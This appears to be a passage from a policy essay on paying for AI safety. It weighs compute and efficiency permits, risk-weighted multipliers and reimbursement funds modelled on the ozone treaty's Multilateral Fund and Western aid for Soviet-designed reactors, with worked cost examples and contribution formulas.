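Measurement is harder still. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, techniques for understanding the inside of a frontier model cannot yet prove to someone else how it works. Evaluators can test what a model does, but showing that it has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one.

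This uncertainty interferes with trade. Suppose evaluators believe that each of two models has somewhere between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Shutting one down so that the other can run might cut the risk to a tenth of what it would have been or multiply it by ten. Without knowing the exchange rate between the two risks, evaluators couldn't tell whether the trade had reduced the danger. Carbon trading avoids this problem because people know that one tonne does as much harm as another, even though they disagree about how much harm that is.

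### Permits for compute

Compute is much closer to a tradable unit. An auditor can calculate the number of operations from the chip hours on a cloud company's bills. For example, 50,000 chips that each carry out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second need 58 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that large data centres are relatively easy to detect and that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Limiting what models can do would be more direct, but Keep the Future Human, which argues for hard limits on compute, says that controlling the abilities of unpredictable software worldwide is virtually impossible.

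In February 2026, Christoph proposed the most developed version of this idea, the risk-weighted permits mentioned earlier. A regulator would identify high-stakes training runs using a compute threshold and other signs of capability, and would cap the total compute for those runs over a given period. A natural threshold is 10^26 FLOP, which Belfield describes as a standard line for extra scrutiny.

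Each developer's multiplier depends on how evaluators rate its safeguards. Christoph gives no values, but at the illustrative multipliers of 0.8 and 1.5 used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs permits for 8 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP respectively. If permits cost €1 million for each 10^24 FLOP, the developer pays €80 million at the lower multiplier and €150 million at the higher one. If the €40 million security upgrade from the earlier example lowered the developer's multiplier from 1.5 to 0.8, the developer would save €70 million on permits, or €30 million after paying for the upgrade.

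Developers could trade permits, so a laboratory that improved its safeguards cheaply could sell its spare permits. The regulator would audit some runs at random rather than watch every one, and would impose penalties that grow with each offence, so that cheating costs more than complying. If cheating saves €70 million and audits catch one cheat in five, the penalty has to exceed €350 million to deter it.

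At the price in this example, auctioning permits for 10^27 FLOP would raise €1 billion for the auditing and evaluation Christoph wants to fund in countries without them. Governments could also agree to accept each other's audits, so that careful developers wouldn't have to repeat them in every country.

Under this design, the regulator counts the compute that developers actually use, so nobody has to guess what they would have used otherwise. The need for such guesses was the problem that did the most damage to the CDM. However, the host countries must agree on a cap, which developing countries never had to do under the CDM.

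Christoph warns that "compute is not harm" and treats permits as one layer of regulation alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. He also expects it to be hard to define high-stakes runs and to keep governments from using the monitoring to spy on private research. Still, he thinks an imperfect price is better than none. His model is the European carbon market, which issued too many permits at first and saw their price crash. Emissions under it have since fallen by roughly 47%.

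European regulators could repair their emissions market by issuing fewer permits because each permit still stood for a tonne of emissions. The same fix would not be enough for AI if a unit of compute is a poor measure of risk, because lowering the cap would reduce the amount of compute without correcting the measure.

The permit market would also be very small. Belfield notes that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. If five companies each did two runs a year, a rich developer could buy up permits to hold back a rival. Compute itself may soon have a more active market. Gupta, in *AI compute has a governance problem*, reports that three regulated exchanges have announced competing products for trading it. But those prices will reflect the scarcity of compute, not the harm it might do.

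### Permits for efficiency

*AI Cap-and-Trade*, from January 2026, uses similar language for a different purpose. It proposes a yearly limit on the power that companies use for inference, or running finished models. It aims to improve efficiency, cut emissions and help smaller companies compete. It would not cap training, because doing so would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental" to leading research.

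Companies would get allowances free, to discourage them from moving abroad. The allocation is:

**allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor**

Output is the number of operations a company performs, the benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per operation, and the assistance factor adjusts the allocation, for example to reward clean energy. Suppose a company performs 100 operations, the benchmark is 0.9 and the factor is 1. The company gets 100 × 0.9 × 1 = 90 allowances. If it needs only 0.8 units of power per operation, it uses 80 allowances and can sell the other 10. A company with the same output that needs 1.1 units per operation has to buy 20.

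The proposal includes a simple model in which a company keeps adding computing until the gain in performance no longer covers the cost. If a is the running cost of each operation, b is the price of a permit for it, and k measures how quickly the gains shrink, the company chooses:

**x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))**

Without permits, b is zero. If k is 1 and the permit costs as much as the operation, use falls by about 29%. The model counts only the number of operations, so one that runs a safety check counts the same as one that writes a phishing email.

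A scheme like this could therefore discourage safety work. OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, so a company with 100 units of customer traffic might need allowances for 120 units. If it switched off the monitoring after receiving them, it could sell the 20 it no longer needed. The regulator could use the assistance factor to give extra allowances to companies that monitor, but then someone would have to judge whose monitoring was good enough.

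### The same compute goes further each year

A tonne of coal will release as much carbon dioxide in 2030 as it does today, but the same amount of compute will probably produce a more capable AI model. The Role of Compute Thresholds cites older research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. In 2025, Scher and colleagues used an estimate of three times a year. Both figures are imprecise because they depend on which abilities researchers compare.

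If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, well under the usual threshold. A regulator that wanted to hold capability steady would have to cut the cap on training compute by two-thirds every year. By comparison, the European carbon market took about two decades to cut emissions by half.

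A cap might speed up the search for better algorithms. *AI Cap-and-Trade* argues that American export controls gave DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, a strong reason to find methods that need less computing power, and treats this as a success. The same effect would be a problem for a scheme meant to limit risk. However, DeepSeek is only one company, and a strict cap might also slow progress if researchers need large experiments to discover new methods.

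One possible correction is to count "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A permit might cover 10^25 FLOP at 2023 algorithmic efficiency. But *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute. The regulator would have to publish a new conversion rate between actual and effective compute every year, and a small change in that rate could be worth millions to developers.

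### What a count of training compute leaves out

Developers can also stay below the threshold by splitting their work. A company that wants to use 10^26 FLOP could train several parts of a system separately, or start with one run and continue training under another name. The European Union's AI Act addresses this by counting all the compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks). *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only the main training run, because otherwise a regulator would have to measure again after each round of fine-tuning. But some changes made after the main run improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and a few improve it as much as a more than twentyfold increase would. If permits cover only the main run, developers will probably put more effort into later improvements.

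Another way to deal with splitting is to require a permit for each chip instead of each run. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* notes that selling permits before anyone builds the hardware makes evasion harder, especially if governments closely monitor the zones where companies may build. The drawback is that a chip used for weather forecasts needs the same permit as one used to train a dangerous model.

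Small models can be dangerous too. Researchers once changed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and it found tens of thousands of candidates in less than six hours. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP for most models but at 10^23, a thousandth as much, for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

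Risk also continues after training. A model that answers millions of people, or runs as thousands of copies, gives more opportunities for misuse than one that stays in a laboratory. *AI Cap-and-Trade* estimates that an average query to a large model takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. At 2.5 billion queries a day, queries would use roughly 7 × 10^26 FLOP a year, seven times as much as the training run in the example. Training permits would not cover this use. Inference permits would, but they would miss accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face attack.

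These gaps explain why regulators use compute mainly to decide which models to examine more closely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it. Permits to train models need a much more accurate measure of risk than thresholds that trigger an evaluation, which can be somewhat wrong without doing much harm.

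### The multiplier brings back judgement

Christoph's multiplier is meant to supply that accuracy, and without it his permits would treat careful and careless developers alike. But compute was attractive because nobody had to judge how safe a model was, and the multiplier requires that judgement. In the example, lowering the multiplier from 1.5 to 0.8 is worth €70 million on a single run, so a developer could profitably spend a lot on persuading, choosing or misleading its evaluators.

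Generous evaluations would also loosen the cap. If the regulator issues permits for 10^27 FLOP and every developer has a multiplier of 1.5, they can use about 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP between them. If every multiplier drops to 0.8, they can use 1.25 × 10^27. The increase is reasonable if the developers have become safer, but otherwise the regulator has almost doubled the amount of risky training without issuing more permits.

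Trading permits makes errors in the risk multipliers worse. Suppose a careful developer gives up a run of 100 units of compute and sells its 80 permits to a careless developer, which can then use 53 units at its multiplier of 1.5. The multipliers imply that each unit is almost twice as risky in the careless developer's hands. If it is actually ten times as risky, the trade increases the total risk more than fivefold.

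Regulators have considered similar multipliers for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and do more damage in some places than others. Fowlie and Muller (2010), in *Designing markets for pollution when damages vary across sources*, studied an American trading programme that treated every tonne alike. They simulated a version in which a plant needed twice as many permits if its emissions did twice the damage. This change would have raised costs by about $12 million a year and reduced damage by about $62 million.

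Their later paper, *Market-based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary Across Sources* (Fowlie and Muller, 2013), instead found that weighting the permits would have left society worse off, because cutting emissions cost more than expected. Varying a pollution charge according to the damage worked better than varying the permits, presumably because companies can pay a charge when reductions prove too expensive. Fowlie and Muller (2019), under the same title, add that weighting always helps if regulators have perfect information. AI regulators know far less about both costs and damage than the officials who managed nitrogen oxides.

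Timing is also a problem, because a developer needs permits before it trains a model, but evaluators can test the model reliably only afterwards. They would have to base the multiplier on the developer's security, staff and record with earlier models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly recommends regulating large developers as organisations rather than individual models. Evaluating the developer is sensible, but a judgement about a whole company is even harder to turn into a number such as 0.8.

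### When one reduction does not offset another

Even measuring each project perfectly would not be enough if the projects affect one another. Suppose five sites hold copies of the same model, and a thief has a 2% chance of success at each of the first four and a 30% chance at the fifth. A thief who knows this attacks the fifth. If the first four each halve their risk to 1% and earn one credit per percentage point of reduction, they have 4 credits to sell, but the chance of theft is still 30%.

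If the fifth site buys those credits as offsets, it may let its own risk rise to 34%. The model is then less secure than before, even though the accounts balance.

The value of a security upgrade therefore depends on what the thief does. The table gives the chance that the thief gets the model. The last row assumes that success at one site doesn't affect the chances at another.

| What the thief does | At the start | First four sites halve their risk | Fifth site cuts its risk to 2% |
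|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the weakest site | 30% | 30% | 2% |
| Picks a site at random | 7.6% | 6.8% | 2% |
| Attacks all five | 35.4% | 32.8% | 9.6% |

Cutting the fifth site's risk to 2% would earn 28 credits, seven times as many as the work at the other four. That ratio is right only if the thief picks a site at random, in which case the work at the fifth site lowers the overall risk by 5.6 percentage points and the work at the other four lowers it by 0.8. Most thieves would not pick at random. Once all five sites are at 2%, improving only one of them would not reduce the risk from a thief who looks for the weakest site, because the other four would still be at 2%.

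Safety research can have the opposite problem, because one result may help everyone. Suppose ten developers each face a 2% chance of a certain accident, and a laboratory in another country publishes a method that halves it. If all ten adopt the method, their reductions add up to ten percentage points, far more than the laboratory could have achieved by improving its own models. A credit that counted only the laboratory's own models would pay it much too little.

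Paying for the whole effect is also difficult because laboratories can duplicate each other's discoveries. If a second laboratory makes the same discovery a month later, it has done just as much work but hasn't reduced the risk any further, whereas a second wind farm can avoid another tonne of emissions. The first laboratory's contribution might then be only that the discovery came a month earlier.

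### Secrecy and capability

Countries can usually report how much coal they burn without revealing anything dangerous, but a detailed record of a data centre's work might show how close a country is to developing a military system or making a commercial breakthrough. Attackers can also use evaluation reports to find a model's weaknesses. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which even a data centre's location or capacity could reveal strategic information.

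Its suggested remedies include a data centre that rival countries build and guard together, and monitoring devices in AI hardware. The most optimistic experts think that making such devices work between governments would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. Until such checks exist, buyers would often have to trust a seller's account of its own risk. Climate scientists could measure HFC-23 in the atmosphere when official reports looked too good, but there is no equivalent way to measure the world's AI risk.

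Some safety work would also be hard to give credit for because it makes models more capable. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Developers use it to make models more helpful and less likely to cause harm, but The Role of Compute Thresholds also lists it among the methods that increase performance.

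Suppose a new training method reduces a developer's multiplier from 1.5 to 1.2 and also improves the model as much as using five times the compute would. A run of 100 units of compute now needs 120 permits instead of 150, but its result is comparable to that of a 500-unit run with the old method. The developer is safer per unit of compute but may be more dangerous overall. An auditor could not tell from the permits whether the developer should receive a credit or pay a charge.

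### Paying for safety that does not last

Reserves like the one for cookstove projects can work for carbon, because the scheme can cancel a reserve credit for each tonne that a forest fire releases. A reserve of AI safety credits would not help much after a model was stolen, because keeping other models secure does not contain the stolen one.

Christoph's permits have a related weakness, because the developer uses them during training but has to maintain its safeguards for as long as the model exists. A company might get a multiplier of 0.8 by promising extensive monitoring, then cut the monitoring budget a year later. The regulator could then demand more permits, but it could not undo the training.

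*AI Cap-and-Trade* mentions a deposit that might suit this problem better. A developer would pay it before releasing a model and get it back with interest if the model caused no safety problems for a set period. This rewards safeguards that last, but a developer could also avoid an accident by luck. A model with a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year has about a 90% chance of causing none in five years. The deposit would also have to be very large to be significant compared with the cost of a disaster.

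Baselines also go out of date quickly. *Certified Safe* (2024) projected that cheaper computing and better methods would cut the cost of training a model with the same abilities from more than $150 million at the time to $1 million by 2028. Suppose the members of a fund pay a country for three years not to train a model that needs 10^26 FLOP. At first, perhaps five developers elsewhere could train one. By the third year, an equally capable model might need only a ninth of the compute, and fifty developers might be able to train it. The payment would then buy much less protection, even though the country had kept its promise.

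Climate policy has more time to correct such mistakes. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, argues that climate damage builds up visibly over decades, so countries can learn from experience and respond to cheating. A race to build artificial general intelligence might be closer to a game with a single round, with much of the progress hidden. This argument concerns extreme cases, and many AI risks will give some warning. But Europe needed years to repair its carbon market, and in that time an AI regulator's original unit would have lost most of its meaning.

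### What can be counted

Parts of AI safety can still be counted, as long as nobody calls them units of risk. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks it is or will soon be possible to verify how many chips a site has, where they are, how a developer divides compute between training and use, and whether the developer follows its declared safety procedures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Chips are the easiest to count because an inspector can match each one to a serial number.

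Inspections can be counted too, but their value does not rise in proportion to their number. Suppose 5 of a country's 100 data centres are hiding forbidden training runs. If inspectors choose 20 sites at random, they have about a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five. With 40 sites the chance is about 93%, so the second 20 inspections add much less than the first 20. A payer can reasonably pay a fixed price for each visit up to an agreed number.

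Completed tests are the hardest of the three to define. The record of a test needs to give the date and the version of the model, since a later version may behave differently, as well as the dangers and level of access that the testing centre's rules would specify. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, can already help with some tests. The developer and the evaluator agree on the code, and both learn the result without the developer revealing its model or the evaluator its questions. This protection may not withstand an attack by a government, so it would suit routine tests better than those with military importance.

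## Would paying the costs directly work better than credits, and who would pay?

Reimbursing a country for its costs does not require a unit of risk or a market to trade it in. The ozone treaty has worked this way since 1991. Its richer members pay developing countries' extra costs of giving up chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and these payments do not entitle anyone to release more of those chemicals elsewhere.

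### How the Multilateral Fund decides what to pay

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set dates for ending the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals. Developing countries got later dates and a Multilateral Fund to help meet them. The treaty's expert advisory body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, describes the rules in its *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). A developing country qualified if its yearly production and use of CFCs and halons (firefighting chemicals) was below 0.3 kilograms per person when it joined, or at any later time until January 1999. By December 2025 the Fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, or about $420,000 a project.

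The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs". The treaty's members listed what counts, including converting machinery, buying patents, training staff and scrapping equipment before it wears out. A government prepares a plan with a UN agency or the World Bank, the Fund's secretariat questions the figures, and an Executive Committee with equal numbers of donor and developing countries decides. The committee meets twice a year. At its mid-2026 meeting, it approved 43 projects in 22 countries for the UN's industrial development agency, at a total cost of $14 million, according to Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*.

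A hypothetical refrigerator factory shows how the Fund reduces a claim. The owner asks for $900,000 to stop using a banned gas: $600,000 for new machines, $200,000 for trials and training, and $100,000 for a year's supply of a more expensive gas. The reviewers find that $150,000 of the machinery would only increase the factory's capacity and that the new process would save $50,000 in electricity, so they reduce the claim to $700,000. A Japanese company owns a fifth of the factory, and the Fund does not pay for shares owned in donor countries, so the claim falls to $560,000. The committee also caps payment per kilogram of the chemical. If the cap is $10 and the factory uses 50,000 kilograms a year, the owner gets $500,000.

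Several of these rules would carry over to AI. The ownership rule would stop a fund from paying an American company to secure its data centre in Kenya, but not from paying Kenya's own inspectors. The Fund also refuses to pay for converting factories built after a cut-off date, so nobody gains by building one just to get the money. An AI fund could likewise refuse to pay for training projects that started after the scheme was announced.

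An AI fund would need a different eligibility rule. The current list of developing countries still includes Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates because it is based on countries' chemical use in the last century. An AI fund might set its limit by computing power per person, but a country can go from almost none to a great deal within a few years of its first large data centre, so the fund would have to revise its list regularly.

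Some factories also need more than one conversion. Many replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but do trap heat. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to cut HFCs too. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, records that factories that had already converted to HFCs could get help a second time. An AI security upgrade might also need replacing after two years, so a fund would have to expect repeat claims.

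### What the ozone money achieved

Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), and the ozone layer is on a path to recovery. The Fund was only part of the reason. The treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it, relatively few companies made the chemicals, and those companies found substitutes. The Fund covered the cost of switching to substitutes that did nearly the same job, but a country that gives up frontier AI has nothing equivalent to switch to.

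Payment did not guarantee lasting compliance either. The Fund had agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC plants, and reported production ended in 2010. In 2018, atmospheric scientists found that emissions of one of the main CFCs had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The treaty's members now plan more monitoring stations and have selected ten locations so far. A fund that had paid for an AI shutdown would have no equivalent of this atmospheric monitoring and might never learn of a violation.

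The Fund's budget is also shrinking. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports the expert panel's updated estimate that developing countries will need $1.23 billion to $1.692 billion in 2027–2029. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, recommended a budget comparable to the record $965 million for the previous three years. allAfrica reports that governments agreed in November 2026 on $695 million, of which $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier. The total is little more than half of the panel's lower estimate.

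Part of the explanation may be that the Fund had not spent the money it already had. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) criticized the underspending as "missed opportunities". Countries need officials to prepare plans before they can use the money, and donors are reluctant to add to an unspent balance. An AI fund that opened with several hundred million dollars and few testing agencies to give it to could have the same problem.

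### The windfall goes, but padding remains

In the earlier illustration, a testing centre spent €1.6 million on 8 extra evaluations and sold the credits for €2.4 million. A fund that paid the agreed cost would save €800,000. The saving is much greater when the work is cheap and the credits sell for a high price. The CDM's buyers were expected to spend billions on destroying HFC-23. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimates that the Multilateral Fund needs $11.76 million over three years for HFC-23 and all its other work on HFC production, though this sum covers far fewer plants.

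A fund still needs a baseline, because the €1.6 million is wasted if the centre would have opened without help.

The new difficulty is that the centre knows its costs better than the fund does. If it claims €260,000 per evaluation when the true cost is €200,000, it keeps €480,000 in total. It also has little reason to economise. If it cuts the cost of an evaluation from €200,000 to €150,000, the fund reimburses it €50,000 less, whereas if it sold credits at a fixed price it would keep that €50,000.

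The fund could respond by paying a standard rate based on what several centres spend, much as the Multilateral Fund limits its payment per kilogram. It could also split any savings with the centre. If the agreed budget is €200,000 and the centre spends €150,000, the fund might pay €175,000. This encourages the centre to spend less, but it pays the centre half of any padding in the original budget, and the fund would have few other centres' budgets to compare that budget with.

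Full reimbursement can also cost the payers more than a measure is worth to them. In the first worked example, they would have paid 10 for protection worth 9. A fund could ask recipients to contribute, as in Morocco, where industry is helping to pay for a centre that cleans used refrigerants. The poorest countries would need an exemption, because their projects may not happen without full payment.

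### Paying to make Soviet-designed reactors safer

The Multilateral Fund mostly helps countries use a safer product. A fund for host countries would more often pay to make a dangerous activity less dangerous while it continued. Western governments tried this with nuclear power in the 1990s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its successors and former allies were running old reactors that lacked the strong containment buildings common in the West. The G7 proposed a fund at its Munich summit in 1992, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development opened the Nuclear Safety Account in 1993. Donors gave it around 260 million ecus, a unit the euro later replaced at one for one.

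The grants paid for fire protection, inspection equipment and other short-term improvements. In exchange, the donors wanted the riskiest reactors to close, or at least not to run longer than planned.

| Plant | Approximate grant (million ecus) | What the recipient agreed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy 1–4, Bulgaria | 24 | To close two reactors in 1997 and two in 1998, if replacement power was ready | They closed in 2002 and 2006 |
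| Ignalina, Lithuania | 35 | Not to replace the fuel channels, which would have limited each reactor's life | The reactors closed in 2004 and 2009 |
| Leningrad, Novovoronezh and Kola, Russia | 75 | Safety reviews and a study of other power sources, with no firm closing dates | Several reactors got longer licences, and some still run |
| Chernobyl, Ukraine | 118 | To close by 2000 | The last reactor closed in December 2000 |

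The old reactors generally did not close as agreed. Chernobyl met its deadline, but the grant was only part of a package that the G7 and Ukraine had outlined in 1995, worth roughly $2.3 billion and consisting mostly of loans. The disaster had also made the plant notorious. In Bulgaria, the government could use the condition about replacement power to say it was not ready. Bulgaria and Lithuania eventually closed their reactors because the European Union made this a condition of membership, which was worth far more to them than the grants.

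Closing the plants also cost much more than improving them. The European Court of Auditors put EU support for decommissioning in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia from 1999 to 2020 at €3.8 billion. The upgrades may also have made closure less urgent, because an operator could point to the new equipment as proof that its reactor was safe. Suppose a reactor has a 0.1% chance of a serious accident each year and will close in five years. Its total risk is about 0.5%. If an upgrade halves the yearly risk but helps the operator win permission to run for 15 years, the total rises to about 0.75%.

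A fund that paid to monitor a risky AI model would face the same problem. It could agree on a retirement date with the developer before paying anything, and withhold part of the money until the developer withdrew the model. The date should not depend on a replacement being ready, because the developer controls when that happens. Even with these terms, the Bulgarian case suggests that a modest grant would not persuade a company to retire a profitable model on time.

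A dispute over who would pay for an accident also held up the projects on Russian reactors, because Western contractors were unwilling to work on them without protection from lawsuits. Evaluators who handle a developer's most capable model would probably want similar protection, so a fund should settle who is liable before it hires them.

### Which AI bills could a fund check?

For excluded countries, most of the costs are ordinary ones, such as a testing agency's salaries and rent. Covering these would be the easiest part of the ozone model to copy. The Multilateral Fund pays for the offices that run ozone policy in developing countries. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel sets aside $129 million over three years for these offices and the Fund's own institutions, about a tenth of its lower estimate of total need.

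Host countries would send more difficult bills.

| Cost | What an auditor could check | What the developer might want to keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Security equipment | Invoices, the installed hardware and the result of a simulated break-in | The layout and any remaining weak points |
| Monitoring | Chip hours, at a standard price | How much business the company does and how its models work |
| Safety staff | The payroll and samples of their work | Research plans and what the best people earn |
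| Outside testing | The evaluators' contract and final report | Flaws that attackers could use |
| Delay | When a training run stopped and restarted | Expected sales and plans for the next model |

Suppose a developer spends €500 million a year on running its models and needs 20% more computing to monitor them. The extra computing costs the developer €100 million, but if customers pay prices 50% higher than the developer's costs, it would be worth €150 million at those prices. The fund would have to state explicitly that it covers only the developer's costs, or developers would profit from monitoring their own models.

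An independent accountant could inspect the records and tell the fund only the final amount. Companies already let accountants see commercial secrets when they file their taxes. But the host government may have military reasons to keep foreign accountants out, and if the fund accepted a figure from the government's own auditors, it would be relying on the country claiming the money.

Many bills for safety measures would also include product improvements. A safety fund could deduct these, following the Multilateral Fund's treatment of the refrigerator factory. If a €40 million security upgrade includes €15 million for faster servers, the fund would pay €25 million. Servers are easy to separate from locks, but research that improves both safety and capability is harder to split, so a cautious fund would leave it out.

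### Pricing a delay

Estimates of what a delay costs can vary enormously with the assumptions behind them. Suppose a company expects a new model to earn €50 million a week for 50 weeks, until its successor replaces it, and then delays the launch by two weeks. The loss could be any of these:

- If the successor is also two weeks late, the company gets all the money, but later. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the delay costs about €5 million.
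- If the successor arrives on the original date, the company loses two weeks of sales, or €100 million.
- If a rival also takes a tenth of the remaining sales, the company loses another €240 million, for a total of €340 million.

The company would claim the largest amount. Its own forecasts would not settle how much it was owed, because it could write them to support its claim. The loss also depends on what its rivals do. If every developer paused together, the third case would disappear and each claim would be much smaller, so a fund that paid for pauses one at a time would pay more for each than a fund that arranged a joint pause.

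A fund could avoid forecasts by paying only for equipment that stands idle. Chips that cost €1 billion and last five years lose about €8 million of their value in two weeks. Inspectors could confirm that the chips were idle, and the price would be known in advance. But developers would usually move the chips to other work during a pause, and should then get less. And €8 million would not persuade a company to pause if it expected to lose €100 million, so the payment would work better as partial compensation for a pause that a government had already ordered.

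The strategic part of the loss from delay has no market price. A government that thinks its military lead depends on a model may not accept any sum for delaying it, and would more likely want its rival to delay as well. A fund is therefore much better suited to covering equipment, staff and testing than to compensating countries for delay.

### How much would it cost?

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024), published on the legal and security policy site Lawfare, reviews the budgets of 20 international organisations to estimate what an AI organisation would cost. The budgets range from $10 million a year for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to the about $3 billion that member states spend on the International Space Station.

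A body that summarised the science of AI might cost between $5 million and $50 million a year, and one that set and enforced standards between $50 million and $500 million. Managing major risks and responding to crises would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Joint research or benefit sharing would cost $1 billion to $10 billion, mainly because of computing and infrastructure. The comparisons behind these figures are rough. AI changes faster than the climate, for instance, so an AI panel would have to report more often than the climate panel does and could not rely as much on volunteers.

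Curl also points out that more money would not remove every obstacle. The US, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the supply of AI hardware and may prefer to write export rules with a few allies rather than hand control to an international body, even a well-funded one.

A fund of $500 million a year could therefore pay to enforce standards and support testing agencies, but not for a large research laboratory. The fund would be about four times the average amount the Multilateral Fund has approved each year since 1991, before adjusting for inflation. The UN agencies and the World Bank charge the Multilateral Fund about 9.6% on top of each project's cost. At that rate, $500 million would pay for about $456 million of projects and $44 million of administration. If 100 countries each got $2 million a year for a testing agency, $256 million would be left for other projects.

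### Who would pay?

The easiest formula to adopt is the one the United Nations uses for its own budget. It assesses countries mainly by national income, with reductions for poor and heavily indebted ones, and no country pays more than 22%. The Multilateral Fund adapts this scale by removing the developing countries and keeping the 22% limit. UNEP's *Decision XXXV/1* gives the result for 2024–2026. The US pays 22%, and the other donors divide the remaining 78% in proportion to their UN shares:

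**donor's share = 78% × (its UN share / the UN shares of all donors except the US)**

Japan's UN share was then 8.033%, and the combined share of all donors except the US was about 46%, so Japan pays 13.6%. China pays nothing because the ozone treaty counts it as a developing country.

The table applies both versions to a fund of $500 million a year. The first uses the current UN scale, for 2025–2027, and the second uses the Multilateral Fund's shares for 2024–2026.

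| Country | Every UN member pays ($ million) | Only the ozone donors pay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| China | 100.0 | 0 |
| Japan | 34.7 | 68.1 |
| Germany | 28.5 | 51.8 |
| United Kingdom | 20.0 | 37.1 |
| South Korea | 11.7 | 0 |
| India | 5.5 | 0 |

Under the first version, the countries with the smallest UN shares would pay $5,000 each. The second makes little sense for AI, since it exempts China, one of the main hosts, and doubles Japan's payment. Either way, the fund depends heavily on the US. If the US refused to pay, the others would have to pay 28% more to keep the total at $500 million.

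The UN scale is familiar and predictable, but it doesn't reflect who creates the risk. Curl recommends linking what members pay to what the organisation does. The UN's shipping agency charges countries according to the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization according to their share of trade. An AI fund could charge by share of frontier compute. If the US had 70% of that compute, China 15% and everyone else 15%, the American contribution to a $500 million fund would rise from $110 million to $350 million. Countries would have a reason to hide chips, which would undermine any chip registry. They might also expect votes in proportion to their payments, although CERN gives each member one vote regardless of how much it contributes.

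A levy on companies' AI revenue would cover those that rent their computing. At 1%, it would raise $500 million a year from OpenAI alone, based on the $50 billion in annual revenue mentioned earlier. However, a company that sells AI as part of an office program or a search engine can choose how much of the price to count as AI revenue. Revenue is also a poor measure of safety, so the levy would charge careful and careless companies at the same rate.

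Governments could also finance the fund by auctioning compute permits, if they ever created such a market. Developers would then pay directly for risky training runs. But the income would fall when training slowed down, so the fund would have the least money after a successful pause, when it might still need to pay inspectors.

A levy on investment would be simpler. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that these four US companies planned to spend about $725 billion this year, mostly on infrastructure such as data centres. A levy of 0.1% would raise:

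**$725 billion × 0.001 = $725 million**

This is more than the Multilateral Fund will have for the next three years. It would add $10 million to the price of a $10 billion data centre, which is unlikely to change anyone's plans. The companies' spending plans are public, so the levy would be easy to calculate, though someone would have to separate Amazon's spending on warehouses from its spending on data centres. The income would be unstable, since the same levy on the $410 billion spent in 2025 would have raised only $410 million. The levy would also miss Chinese developers entirely, and American companies would point that out.

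Charging the companies also answers part of the objection to paying host countries, because the money would come from the industry that creates the risk. The fund could then reimburse only the companies that spend money on safety measures. Suppose five developers each contribute €100 million, and three of them spend €150 million each on monitoring, which the fund reimburses. The fund pays out €450 million and has €50 million left for testing agencies in poorer countries. All five developers end up €100 million poorer, whether or not they did any monitoring, so monitoring no longer puts a company at a disadvantage.

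### The trouble with voluntary money

Governments find it easier to promise money than to accept a formula that sets their contributions. According to Curl, voluntary contributions make up over 75% of the World Health Organization's budget and 95% of the International Organization for Migration's. Donors can withdraw this money at any time. Some observers thought the World Health Organization was slow to declare Covid-19 an emergency because it feared losing Chinese money. An AI fund would often have to make decisions that upset either the US or China, such as finding that a leading developer had broken the rules, and that developer's government might be one of the fund's largest donors.

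Curl therefore argues that an AI organisation should be able to do its essential work even if every voluntary contribution stopped. For its other work, it could limit any one donor's share of a programme and decide in advance which conditions donors may attach. It should also be patient with members that cannot pay. CERN suspended Greece's fees during the country's debt crisis in 2011, when Greece would otherwise have had to choose between paying them and funding its own research institutes. A member that can pay but refuses could lose its vote or its access to the organisation's services.

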